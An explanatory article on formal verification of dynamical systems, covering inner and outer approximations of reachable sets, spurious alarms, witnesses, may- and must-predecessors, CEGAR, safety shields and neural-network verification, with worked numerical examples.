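# Inner approximations as proof that an unsafe or goal state can really be reached

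## What a verifier's alarm says and what would confirm it

In formal verification, an *inner approximation* is a set that contains only states a system can really reach. Engineers compute such sets to prove that a system can reach an unsafe state or a goal. They need this proof because most verifiers compute a set that contains every state the system can reach and usually some it cannot, so a warning may concern only unreachable states.

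Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as its designers require. Reachability analysis is a common method for systems that change over time, such as drones or power grids. It starts from a model of the system, a set of possible starting states, and a set of possible inputs or disturbances. A state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a drone's position, speed and battery charge. The *reachable set* contains every state the system can be in at a given time, or within a span of time, from any allowed start and under any allowed input. The system is safe if this set contains no unsafe states.

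Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2023), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Reachability Analysis with Support Functions*, give the definition in symbols. Write ξ(t, x(0), u(·)) for the state at time t of the run that starts in x(0) and receives the input u(·). The reachable set at time t is then

R(t) = { ξ(t, x(0), u(·)) : x(0) ∈ X₀, and u(θ) ∈ U for every θ from 0 to t },

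where X₀ is the set of allowed starts and U the set of allowed inputs.

In general, this set cannot be computed exactly. Starts and disturbances vary continuously, so there are infinitely many runs, and simulating them one by one would never finish. Solving the equations by formula usually fails too, because most differential equations have no closed-form solution, as Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám point out in *Under-approximate Flowpipes for Non-linear Continuous Systems*. Even for linear systems, which are among the simplest, Wetzlinger and colleagues say that nobody can compute the exact set in general. Hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching (a car and its gearbox, for example), are harder still. Their verification is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, and according to *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) even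 plain reachability is decidable only for the most restrictive classes. Even a single step can be hard to compute. Finding the tightest interval around the values of a polynomial in several variables is NP-hard, as *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017) notes, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

### Two approximations, three verdicts

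Verifiers therefore compute something close to the reachable set and make sure that any error falls on a chosen side. An *outer approximation* contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. An inner approximation contains only reachable states, though possibly not all of them. (Many papers write "over-approximation" and "under-approximation" for the same two things.) With ⊆ for "lies inside", the three sets form a chain:

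inner set ⊆ reachable set ⊆ outer set.

If the outer set has no state in common with the unsafe set, the system is safe, because every reachable state lies in the outer set. If the inner set contains an unsafe state, the system is unsafe, because every state in the inner set is reachable. If the outer set overlaps the unsafe set but the inner set does not, the two approximations don't show whether the system is safe, because the unsafe states in the gap between them may or may not be reachable.

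An *alarm* is a verifier's report that it could not rule out an unsafe state, because the outer set overlaps the unsafe set. A *spurious alarm* is one where no real run reaches any of the states the two sets share.

Proving a system safe and proving it unsafe take very different amounts of work. Wetzlinger (2024), in *Toward Automated Verification of Dynamical Systems Using Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis*, distinguishes verification, which has to show that no behaviour is unsafe, from falsification, which has to show that one particular behaviour is. Falsification therefore needs only one run that ends in the unsafe set, which a single simulation can provide.

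### One function and two alarms

As an example, suppose the state is a single number x that starts anywhere from 0 to 1, and the system takes one step, to f(x) = x − x². The function is 0 at both ends of the interval, and its graph is a parabola that peaks at x = 0.5 with the value 0.25. The reachable set is therefore exactly [0, 0.25].

A verifier without the algebra might use interval arithmetic, which calculates with intervals instead of numbers. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. With x = [0, 1], the product x · x is [0, 1] and its negative is [−1, 0], so adding x gives [−1, 1]. This is a valid outer approximation, but it is eight times as wide as the true range.

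The surplus arises because the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated variables. The upper end, 1, comes from putting x = 1 in the first and x = 0 in the second, though no single x can be both. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) calls this the dependency problem and describes it as the main reason interval arithmetic overestimates. It can prevent the proof of even trivial claims. In *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007), the expression 2x − x on [0, 1] evaluates to [−1, 2], which is too wide to prove that x is at least 0. The surplus can also grow without limit. For x between 0 and h, the values of e⁻ˣ all lie between 0 and 1, yet summing its power series term by term in intervals gives a result at least eʰ − 1 wide, according to *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer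 Assisted Proofs in Analysis*. For h = 10, that is more than 22,000.

If "unsafe" means a value of at least 0.5, the outer set [−1, 1] overlaps the unsafe set and the verifier raises an alarm. The alarm is spurious, because the true values never exceed 0.25. If "unsafe" instead means at least 0.2, the verifier computes the same interval and raises the same alarm, but now the danger is real, since x = 0.5 leads to 0.25. An alarm alone is therefore no evidence of a fault, because a coarse calculation produces one whether or not the fault exists.

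Rewriting the function can remove the spurious alarm. A 1966 theorem by Ramon Moore guarantees that interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a continuous function when each variable occurs only once in the expression. Completing the square turns x − x² into 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², where x occurs once. Here x − 0.5 ranges over [−0.5, 0.5] and its square over [0, 0.25], so the function ranges over [0, 0.25], well below 0.5. The program must treat squaring as a single operation that never gives a negative number. If it multiplies x − 0.5 by itself with the ordinary product rule, it gets [−0.25, 0.25] for the square and [0, 0.5] for the function, and the alarm remains because 0.5 counts as unsafe.

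Unlike rewriting the expression, splitting the interval takes only computing time, not insight. The method divides [0, 1] into equal pieces, evaluates x − x² on each, and combines the results. The highest upper end is 0.75 with two pieces and 0.5 with four. With five it falls to 0.44, which no longer raises the alarm. Choosing the number of pieces is like choosing the length of the time step in a real verifier. Wetzlinger and colleagues name poor tuning of such parameters as one of the main sources of spurious counterexamples, so a more careful calculation is a sensible first response to an alarm.

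But refining the outer set can't be the only response. With the limit at 0.2, no number of pieces will remove the alarm, because the true range passes 0.2. Someone who only knows how to refine will keep going without ever learning whether one more round would be enough. To confirm the alarm, they need a *witness*, which is a run or a set of states that proves that the unsafe set is reached. Here the witness is x = 0.5, and checking it takes one subtraction.

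Two evaluations can give a whole set of reachable states. Since f is continuous, with f(0) = 0 and f(0.5) = 0.25, it takes every value in between, so [0, 0.25] is an inner approximation. This argument requires continuity, because a program with a branch could jump from 0 to 0.25 and skip everything between. In several dimensions, the same concern means that the candidate set must be connected, or all in one piece, which Chen and colleagues have to prove separately for their inner sets. Other methods include a generalised mean value theorem, which *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (2026) uses to bound a range from the inside as well as the outside.

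An inner set can mislead in the opposite direction, by missing unsafe states that the system can reach. Suppose an engineer tests f at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The largest value is 0.16, so by continuity [0, 0.16] is a correct inner approximation. It does not reach the unsafe set, which starts at 0.2. The system is still unsafe, but the engineer tested only on either side of the starting points that lead to the unsafe set. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) observe in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry relies widely on sampling because it scales, and that sampling can find violations but cannot give a formal guarantee. Like a batch of passed tests, an inner set that misses the unsafe set does not prove that the system is safe.

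It makes sense, then, to tighten both sets at once until one of them settles the question. The verifier that Wetzlinger and colleagues built for linear systems does this with upper and lower bounds, and returns a counterexample when the system is unsafe. They claim a correct result "in decidable cases", and that qualification matters when a system is safe with no margin, as it is here if "unsafe" means strictly greater than 0.25. Splitting brings the upper end closer to 0.25 but always leaves it slightly above, so the alarm never disappears, and no witness exists to confirm it. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* proves that a complete method is possible for robust properties, roughly those that would survive a small disturbance, which excludes the case with no margin.

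All these verdicts apply only to the model. Wetzlinger assumes reliable hardware and correctly implemented algorithms, and Wetzlinger and colleagues do not account for rounding errors. A witness proves that the model can reach an unsafe state, but whether the real machine can depends on how accurately the model describes it.

### Safety, liveness and reaching a goal

So far "unsafe" has meant a region of states to avoid, but the general notion is wider. A *safety* property says that something bad never happens, and formally, a finite piece of behaviour is enough to violate it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: the water in a tank never falls below one litre, and a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. A violation of either rule occurs at a particular moment, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

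A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite record can refute it by itself, because the good thing might still happen later. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone that must eventually reach its destination, which is a liveness property. Adding a 30-minute deadline turns this into a safety property, because an observer can tell after 30 minutes if the drone has failed.

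Most practical tasks require both. A *reach-avoid specification* requires the system to reach a goal set G without ever entering an unsafe set A. Akinwande and colleagues state it for a system that runs for T steps. From every allowed start, there must be some step, up to T, at which every state the system could be in lies inside G. No state reachable from any allowed start may lie in A at any step. In the example above, let the goal be a value of at least 0.2. The inner set [0, 0.25] overlaps the goal, which proves that the goal can be reached from some start. But from x = 0 the system lands on 0, outside the goal, so the specification fails. This is why Akinwande and colleagues distinguish between states from which at least one run reaches a set (its may-predecessors) and states from which every run does (its must-predecessors).

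### Why a shield can block a harmless route

A verifier checks a system before anyone uses it, while a *shield* blocks or replaces an agent's actions as the system runs so that a formal specification holds. The agent is usually a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, so it may try dangerous ones. Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the agent, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. They compute the shield in advance from the safety specification and an *abstraction* of the environment, a simplified model in which one abstract state stands for many concrete ones. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the system in the winning region, the set of states from which it can keep meeting the specification whatever the environment does.

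Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add six. It does so even when somebody is drawing water and the level would hardly move, as happens on many days. In a similar state, the shield forbids closing the valve, and Alshiekh and colleagues concede that the failure might never happen and that the abstraction leaves no way to be sure.

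The proof that the shield interferes as little as possible shows only that, for every blocked action, there is some environment consistent with the abstraction in which allowing the action would risk a violation that the shield could no longer prevent. That environment need not be the real one. A coarser abstraction admits more environments besides the real one, so the shield blocks more actions while still meeting the proof's definition of minimal interference.

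Caution can lower performance even when the danger is real. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver a package past a building, in wind with a 5% chance of pushing it off course. With a shield that tolerated no risk, the drone still arrived, but it took a longer route and earned a lower final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it take a shorter path between the buildings. The wind really could have blown the drone into a wall, so the lower reward came from the strict standard rather than an error in the calculation.

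A shield that relies on an outer approximation of danger can block safe actions. When a verifier cannot decide a case, it raises an alarm that a person can investigate, but a shield must permit or block the action immediately. To guarantee safety, it must treat every undecided case as dangerous. In the earlier example of the function x − x², with the limit at 0.5, a shield that uses the interval [−1, 1] forbids the step, although no start leads above 0.25. If the agent can reach the goal only through that step, it stays safe but never reaches the goal.

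## Which kind of witness each claim needs

"The goal is reachable" may mean that some run reaches the goal set, that every run reaches it, or that a controller can force the system into it. For example, a system that steps from x to x − x² can reach a goal of 0.2 or above from some starting values, but not from 0. The first claim can therefore be true when the second is false. A set that proves one of these claims may be no evidence for another.

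### Some runs or every run

In a simple example, a system takes one step, x₁ = x₀ + w, where w is a disturbance that nobody controls, such as wind, and can take any value from −0.2 to 0.2. The goal is to land in [0, 1]. From x₀ = 0.5, the system lands in [0.3, 0.7], so it reaches the goal whatever the disturbance. From x₀ = −0.1, it lands in [−0.3, 0.1] and reaches the goal only if w is at least 0.1.

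Akinwande and colleagues define the two kinds of starting state in formulas. Write next(y, t) for the set of states the system can be in t steps after it was in y. The may-predecessors of a set X are then

prev_A(X, t) = { y : next(y, t) ∩ X ≠ ∅ },

and the must-predecessors are

prev_G(X, t) = { y : next(y, t) ⊆ X }.

So y is a may-predecessor if next(y, t) has at least one state in common with X, and a must-predecessor if the whole of next(y, t) lies inside X. (The letters stand for "allowable" and "guaranteed".)

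In the example, next(y, 1) is the interval [y − 0.2, y + 0.2]. It overlaps [0, 1] when y + 0.2 ≥ 0 and y − 0.2 ≤ 1, so the may-predecessors are [−0.2, 1.2]. It lies inside [0, 1] when y − 0.2 ≥ 0 and y + 0.2 ≤ 1, so the must-predecessors are [0.2, 0.8]. A start of 0.1 is only a may-predecessor, because it usually leads to the goal but a disturbance of −0.2 takes it to −0.1.

For linear systems, both calculations are standard set operations. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) defines the Minkowski sum of two sets as all points obtained by adding a member of one to a member of the other. The Minkowski difference contains only the points that stay inside the larger set whichever member of the smaller set is added to them. Here the sum extends the goal by 0.2 at each end, and the difference trims it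 by the same amount.

Over more steps the disturbances add up, so more starting states can reach the goal and fewer are certain to. Two steps before the goal, the may-predecessors are [−0.4, 1.4] and the must-predecessors have shrunk to [0.4, 0.6]. Three steps before it, the may-predecessors have grown to [−0.6, 1.6], but there are no must-predecessors, because the state can drift by 0.6 in either direction and the goal is only 1 wide.

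Without a disturbance, next(y, t) is a single state, so the may- and must-predecessors are the same set. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) and *Bracketing backward reach sets of a dynamical system* (Le Mézo, Jaulin and Zerr) both study systems of this kind, so "the backward reachable set" is unambiguous in both papers. In a system with wind, the phrase could mean either set, and anyone using it has to decide which.

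### Intersection and containment

An overlap with the unsafe set proves that the system can reach an unsafe state only if the computed set is an inner approximation of the reachable states. Proving safety takes an outer approximation that doesn't overlap the unsafe set. In these tests and the others, errors in the computed set may make the test harder to pass but must never make it easier.

Checking that a set of predecessors contains every start state requires an inner approximation of that set, because an outer one may include start states that aren't predecessors. But checking that a forward reachable set fits inside the goal requires an outer approximation, because an inner one may leave out reachable states that lie outside the goal.

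| Claim | Set to compute | Approximation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some run ends in the unsafe set | Forward reachable set | Inner | Intersects the unsafe set |
| Some run ends in the unsafe set | May-predecessors of the unsafe set | Inner | Intersects the start set |
| No run ever enters the unsafe set | Forward reachable set over the whole time span | Outer | Has no state in common with the unsafe set |
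| Every run from every start is in the goal at time t | Forward reachable set at time t | Outer | Lies inside the goal |
| Every run from every start is in the goal at time t | Must-predecessors of the goal, t steps back | Inner | Contains the start set |
| A controller can force the goal from every start | States from which some control works against every disturbance | Inner | Contains the start set |
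| A controller can keep every start out of the unsafe set | States from which no control can rule out entry during the time span | Outer | Has no state in common with the start set |
| Every state in the goal is one that some run reaches | Forward reachable set | Inner | Contains the goal |

Both "inner" and "must" matter in the row on must-predecessors. Suppose the starts are [0.1, 0.5]. An outer approximation of the must-predecessors might be [0.1, 0.9], and a correct inner approximation of the may-predecessors might be [−0.1, 1.1]. Both contain all the starts, so both tests pass, but the conclusions are wrong because the system can still go from 0.1 to −0.1. Akinwande and colleagues restrict their own method in the same way. They use over-approximated may-predecessors only to prove that the system avoids a set, and they require under-approximated must-predecessors to prove that it reaches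 the goal.

Even with a single inner set, overlapping a target and containing it prove different things. In *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, Goubault and Putot (2019) analyze a cannon that fires over a wall. The bullet's mass is uncertain, and its launch speed and angle can vary within limits. The outer set clears the wall, so no shot hits it. The inner set contains all of one target, a band of heights from 3 to 4 between times 0.75 and 1. This proves that for every point in the band and every possible mass, some speed and angle will put the bullet there. The inner set only overlaps a second, moving target, which proves that the cannon can hit some part of it.

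Goubault and Putot call the problem of covering a whole target while avoiding the unsafe set "sweep-avoid", and suggest using it for path planning. Full coverage does not mean that every shot hits the target. A badly aimed bullet can pass above the band even though the cannon can reach every point in it.

### When an outer approximation proves arrival

Contrary to a common view, proving that a system reaches the goal does not always require an inner approximation. Kochdumper and Althoff express this view in *Computing Non-Convex Inner-Approximations of Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Continuous Systems*, where they write that proving that a system avoids the unsafe set takes an outer approximation, while proving that it reaches the goal "requires an inner-approximation of the reachable set".

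An outer approximation of a backward set can't prove that a goal will be reached, because it may add states to the must-predecessors (the states from which every run reaches the goal) from which some runs miss. An outer approximation of a forward set also fails when some runs hit the goal and others miss it. It contains the misses too, so it can't fit inside the goal, and only an inner set or a single run can prove that a hit is possible.

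But if every run reaches the goal at the same time, a forward outer set can prove it. In the example, let the starting states be [0.3, 0.6]. The exact reachable set after one step is [0.1, 0.8], and a verifier might return the slightly larger interval [0.05, 0.85]. This interval contains every state the system can be in after that step and lies inside the goal [0, 1], so every run is in the goal. The unreachable states in the interval don't affect the proof, because they are in the goal too.

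The proof works only if the outer set describes one moment, or a short span around it. A set for the whole period would include the starting states and everything on the way, so it would fit inside the goal only if the system had never been outside. Every run must also last until that moment. If the equations stopped having a solution halfway, the reachable set would be empty, and an empty set fits inside any goal. Goubault and Putot rule this out by assuming that each starting state and input together give exactly one run for the whole period.

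The practical difficulty is making the outer set small enough. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes a forward method that builds one set after another, and notes that finding a sequence that ends inside the goal can be very hard. Sidrane and Tumova work backward from the goal, shrinking the set at each step so that it contains only states certain to reach the goal. Still, the outer set is often worth trying first. For a drone model with 14 state variables, Goubault and Putot computed the outer sets in 6.3 seconds, but computing both the inner and outer sets took 996 seconds.

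Goubault and Putot consider it a strong condition to require that the outer set fit inside the target, and they instead require that an inner set overlap the target. This test is easier to pass but proves less, and the typical mistake is to overlook that. Suppose the system starts in [0.1, 0.6], where the exact reachable set is [−0.1, 0.8]. A correct inner approximation could be [0, 0.7]. This lies completely inside the goal, so someone might report that the system will reach its goal. But from 0.1 the system can land on −0.1, which is outside the goal. The inner approximation can leave out exactly the runs that fail, so its position gives no information about them. The must-predecessors [0.2, 0.8] do not contain the start 0.1, so the correct test fails, as it should.

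The drone example shows how easily an existence proof can be mistaken for a stronger result. Goubault and Putot prove that, from some of the allowed starts, the drone reaches a roll angle of 5 degrees within 5 seconds without exceeding 0.15 degrees of pitch, and they take this to show that the controller behaves well. The pitch limit can come from the outer set and so hold for every start. The roll result comes from the inner set, so it would also hold for a controller that reached 5 degrees from only a few of the starts.

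### Disturbances and control inputs

Suppose the system also has a control input u, which can take any value from −0.1 to 0.1, so that x₁ = x₀ + w + u. Although u and w enter the equation in the same way, an engineer proving that a controller can force the goal may choose the most helpful u but must allow for the least helpful w.

From x₀ = 0.1, the disturbance alone could carry the system to −0.1. If the controller adds 0.1, the system lands between 0 and 0.4, inside the goal. From 0.9, subtracting 0.1 works the same way. The set of states from which a controller can force the goal is therefore [0.1, 0.9], wider than the must-predecessors [0.2, 0.8] because the control cancels part of the disturbance.

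If [0, 1] is an unsafe set instead, the controller tries to keep the system out of it. From −0.15, a strong gust would push the system into the set, but with u = −0.1 the system gets no further than −0.05. From −0.05, the same correction isn't enough. The controller can't rule out a collision from any state in [−0.1, 1.1], which is narrower than the set of may-predecessors, [−0.2, 1.2].

Wetzlinger and Althoff describe control and disturbance as the players in a two-player game. They ask for an inner approximation when the target is a goal, so that every state in it can be steered to the goal, and an outer approximation when the target is unsafe, so that it includes every state from which control cannot avoid the target. The literature calls the set for a goal "maximal" and the set for an unsafe target "minimal". According to *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear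 Systems* (2016), these names refer to whether the control makes the set as large or as small as possible. The names do not indicate how strong the guarantee is.

What a witness proves depends on which of its inputs the controller chose. A run that reaches the goal with the help of a gust of wind proves only that success is possible. If the run relies on a control input that would have worked in any wind, it proves that the controller can succeed every time from that start. For an unsafe run, a gust that the model allows is enough to make the failure real, because the controller can't prevent the gust. But if the run needs a control input that the installed controller would never give, it isn't a failure of that controller.

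It also matters whether the controller knows the disturbance before it acts. This makes no difference in the original example, but it does if the goal shrinks to [0, 0.3]. The disturbance alone spreads the outcomes over a width of 0.4, so no u chosen in advance can keep them all in the goal. A controller that measures w first succeeds from any start in [0.1, 0.2], because it can correct w = 0.2 with u = −0.1 and w = −0.2 with u = 0.1. Goubault and Putot's robust sets assume the controller has this knowledge, since they require only that each disturbance have some suitable control, which may differ between disturbances. In the cannon example, the right aim may depend on the bullet's mass, so a gunner who doesn't know the mass has no guarantee. Goubault and Putot mention the stronger version, where one control works against all disturbances, as the natural choice when nobody can observe the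 disturbance. Their way of computing it is convenient only for a finite list of controls.

A related mix-up concerns the starts. Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, considers a point that moves to the right at speed 1 and can steer up or down at up to the same speed. It starts in a box that extends from 0 to 2 horizontally, and an obstacle extends from 5 to 7. Someone might collect all the states that the point reaches from some start, whatever the steering, and check whether they touch the obstacle. Both answers can be wrong:

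- If the starts range from −4 to 4 in height and the obstacle from −2 to 2, the collected states extend as far as 6 and touch the obstacle. Yet every start can avoid it, because the point has at least 3 units of time in which to move up or down.
- If the starts range from −2 to 2 and the obstacle from −4 to 4, the collected states end at 4 and do not touch it. Yet a point that starts at position 2 and height 0 can't get out of the way in time.

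The condition "whatever the steering, some start arrives here" does not show that a collision is unavoidable, because it allows a different start for each way of steering. In an unavoidable collision, the same start leads to the collision whatever the steering. Mitchell proves that forward sets of this kind give no information about whether a safe input exists, and that the corresponding backward set, taken over the whole time span, gives the right answer.

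Goubault and Putot nevertheless use such a forward set to draw a conclusion about safety. In their example, a car's controller has two uncertain settings, and any position beyond 0.95 is unsafe. Because the forward set misses the unsafe region, they conclude that some settings keep the car out of it from every start. By Mitchell's result, this inference fails in general, since settings that keep the car away from one unsafe position might let it into another. It would hold here if one choice of settings kept the car away from 0.95 at all times, because the car starts near 0 and has to cross 0.95 to reach any unsafe position.

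### One arrival time or many

In the forward version of Akinwande and colleagues' goal condition, each start state can reach the goal at a different step. Their backward version uses a single step t for all start states and requires the set of must-predecessors t steps before the goal to contain the whole start set.

Suppose a trolley moves exactly 0.5 forward at each step, can start anywhere from 0 to 1.9, and has the goal [2, 3]. From 0 it reaches the goal in four steps, and from 1.9 it takes one. The trolley reaches the goal from every start, so the forward version holds. The backward version fails because the possible positions always span a width of 1.9 and the goal is only 1 wide, so they are never all inside it at the same step.

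Sidrane and Tumova avoid this by checking whether the union of the backward sets for all the steps contains the start set. The trolley arrives after two steps from [1, 2] and after four from [0, 1], and together these intervals cover every start. The same idea works forward if we split the starts into [0, 1] and [1, 1.9] and check the positions after four steps for the first piece and after two for the second.

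With a disturbance, even choosing a separate step for each start can fail. Suppose the trolley starts at 0 and moves anywhere from 0.5 to 1 at each step. After two steps it is somewhere in [1, 2], after three in [1.5, 3], and after four in [2, 4]. None of these intervals lies inside the goal [2, 3], nor does any later one. Still, every run visits the goal, because no step is long enough to jump over it. The arrival time depends on the disturbance, so no single step works for every run. Mitchell proves that, in general, fixing the time before the input is known can only shrink the set of states that must arrive. A verifier that looks for one step per start may therefore fail to prove a true claim, though it will not prove a false one.

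For an unsafe set, a visit at any time counts. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) calls the states that reach a target at one specific time a reachable set, and those that reach it at any time within a period a reachable tube. Safety analysis needs the tube because, as Mitchell points out, a system can pass through the unsafe set and leave it before the time of the check.

Le Mézo and colleagues count a path as successful if it enters the goal, even if it leaves again. The trolley that starts at 1.9 and moves 0.5 per step is in the goal after one step and past it after three. If a clamp at the goal closes at a fixed moment, the engineer has to prove that every run is in the goal at that moment, not just that each run gets there at some time.

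## Checking an alarm by replaying it as one run

One unsafe run is enough to confirm an alarm, so the check that takes the least computation is to replay a candidate run from the verifier. Replaying a run means computing it step by step in the concrete model, the detailed model that the verifier simplified. If the replayed run enters the unsafe set, it is a witness and the alarm is real. Many papers call such a run a counterexample because it refutes the claim that the system is safe.

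A candidate has to include everything the replay needs. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) defines it as a start state, an input signal and a time. *BDD for Complete Characterization of a Safety Violation in Linear Systems* (Goyal, Bergman and Duggirala, 2023) defines a counterexample as the start state alone, provided some allowed input leads from there to the unsafe set. With only the start state, an engineer would have to find that input again before the replay. The engineer must also check that the start state and the inputs are allowed. If the system has a fixed controller, it should choose the control inputs during the replay.

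*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluating a neural network once is enough to check a counterexample, while proving that none exists is NP-hard. It adds that verifiers sometimes contain programming bugs even when their algorithms are sound. A successful replay is still valid in that case, because it doesn't rely on the verifier's calculations.

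A replay that misses the unsafe set shows that the candidate is spurious, but the alarm may still be real. In the earlier example of x − x², the interval calculation got its upper bound by using x = 1 in the first term and x = 0 in the second, so these are the obvious candidates. Both lead to 0 and miss the unsafe set whether it starts at 0.5, where the alarm is spurious, or at 0.2, where it is real.

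### Following an abstract path

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses spurious candidates to improve the verifier's simplified model. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2025) describes the usual kind of abstraction, in which one abstract state has a transition to another if at least one concrete state in the first has a transition to a concrete state in the second. Every concrete run then has a matching abstract path, but some abstract paths have no matching run.

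Suppose a system has five states, starts in 1 or 2, and is unsafe in 5. Its only transitions are 1→3, 2→3 and 4→5. The abstraction groups the states into A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 4} and Bad = {5}. CEGAR then works as follows:

1. **Build the abstract transitions.** A→B exists because of 1→3, and B→Bad exists because of 4→5.
2. **Search for an unsafe path.** The verifier finds A→B→Bad and raises an alarm.
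3. **Replay the path.** From the start states {1, 2}, the system can only reach 3. State 3 has no transition to 5, so no run follows the path.
4. **Refine the abstraction.** The verifier splits B into B₁ = {3} and B₂ = {4}.
5. **Search again.** The only abstract transitions are now A→B₁ and B₂→Bad. No path leads from A to Bad, so the system is safe.

The split works because it separates state 3, where real runs arrive, from state 4, where the step to Bad begins. Splitting A into {1} and {2} would not have helped, because both pieces would still lead to B.

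For large systems, a program can find the split automatically. It writes the path as a logical formula, where ∧ means "and":

Start(x₁) ∧ Step(x₁, x₂) ∧ Step(x₂, x₃) ∧ Unsafe(x₃).

If a solver finds values that satisfy the formula, those values describe a real run. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the path is infeasible, and the program can extract conditions called Craig interpolants from the proof. An interpolant at the middle of the path is a condition on x₂ that follows from the part of the formula before that point and contradicts the part after it. In the example, "x₂ = 3" is an interpolant because every run satisfies it after one step and no state that satisfies it leads to 5. Adding it to the abstraction splits B as above.

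The formula does not mention A or B, so its proof rules out every two-step run to an unsafe state. Longer unsafe paths may remain, as Rümmer points out, and each may need another round. The abstraction also grows quickly, because k yes-or-no conditions can distinguish up to 2ᵏ abstract states, which is more than a million for 20 conditions. Newer tools often build only the states they need.

### What a miss leaves open

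If the transition 2→3 is changed to 2→4, the abstraction and its alarm stay the same, but the alarm is now real because the system can go from 2 to 4 to 5. An engineer who replays the path only from state 1 reaches 3 and stops. Trying every starting state would find the violation, but nobody can do that one run at a time in a system with continuous states.

| Result of the replay | What it proves | What to do next |
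|---|---|---|
| The run enters the unsafe set | The model can reach an unsafe state | Check that the numerical error is small enough |
| A proof shows that no run follows the path | This path is spurious, though others may be real | Refine the abstraction and search again |
| The run misses, and there is no such proof | Nothing about the alarm | Try other starts and inputs, or refine |

A failed search can easily be mistaken for a proof that the path is infeasible, and an older method for hybrid systems shows how this can happen. The method in *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2019) starts from an abstract path, which lists the system's modes (a car's gears, for example) in order and gives an outer approximation of the states reachable in each. An optimiser then tries to build a real run with one piece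 per mode, choosing where each piece starts and how long it lasts. At first the pieces do not join up, so the optimiser adjusts them to reduce the total gap. If the gap reaches zero and the pieces respect the rules of every mode, they form a single run.

The outer approximations limit where each piece can start and end and how long it can last, without excluding any real run. Bogomolov and colleagues tested the method on 19 problems, including a platoon of vehicles and an object moving across a grid. The optimiser found a counterexample in all 19 with these limits but in only 7 without them, although it was faster without them on 4 of those 7.

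In one of the grid problems, the verifier produced 275 abstract paths, and the optimiser turned only one of them into a run. When the program was set to stop at its first success, it needed 231 attempts and about ten hours. The failures do not prove that the remaining paths are spurious, because the optimiser follows gradients, stops after 20,000 iterations, and can settle in a local minimum when a better solution exists. Bogomolov and colleagues write that a path has no real run if no solution closes the gap completely. That is true of the exact minimum, which the optimiser may not find.

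### Candidates from a neural-network bound

Verifiers for neural networks get candidates with almost no extra computation. For an image classifier, let m(x) be the correct label's score minus a wrong label's score. The wrong label never overtakes the correct one if m(x) is positive for every allowed version x of an image. Finding the exact minimum of m is hard, so the verifier replaces each neuron's curved or bent function with straight-line bounds, a step called relaxation. This gives a linear function w·x + b that is never greater than m(x), so the network is safe if the linear function's minimum is positive.

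If the minimum is negative, the verifier can use the input that produces it as a candidate counterexample. A linear function on a box has its minimum at a corner, and the signs of w determine which one. Suppose the bound is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, and both inputs range from 0 to 1. The minimum is −2.5, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. To replay the candidate, the verifier evaluates the real network at (0, 1). If m(0, 1) is zero or negative, the alarm is real. If it is positive, this candidate is spurious, but some other input may still be a counterexample.

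*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses the spurious candidate to decide what to refine. It deals with ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The verifier can split the problem into one case where a neuron's input is at least 0 and another where it is negative. The neuron is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears. A large network has thousands of neurons, and verification time depends heavily on which ones the verifier splits.

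The neuron with the widest range of inputs is not always the best one to split, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Neuron A has inputs from −2 to 18 and neuron B from −4 to 4. For each, the upper bound is the straight line from 0 at the lower end of the range to the true output at the upper end. At the spurious candidate, A's input is 8. Its upper bound is 0.9 × 8 + 1.8 = 9, which is 1 more than the true output of 8. B's input is 0, where its upper bound is 2 and its true output is 0. B has the narrower range, but its error at the candidate is twice as large, so the verifier should split B.

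Their full rule multiplies this error by the neuron's influence on the final bound. It counts only errors in the upper line, because the verifier already adjusts the slope of the lower line. Li and colleagues added the rule to an existing verifier, α-β-CROWN, and compared it with BaBSR, an established rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound. The table shows averages per problem on three networks for the CIFAR-10 image set and one for handwritten digits.

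| Network | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, Li and colleagues | Seconds, BaBSR | Seconds, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 9.80 | 7.07 |
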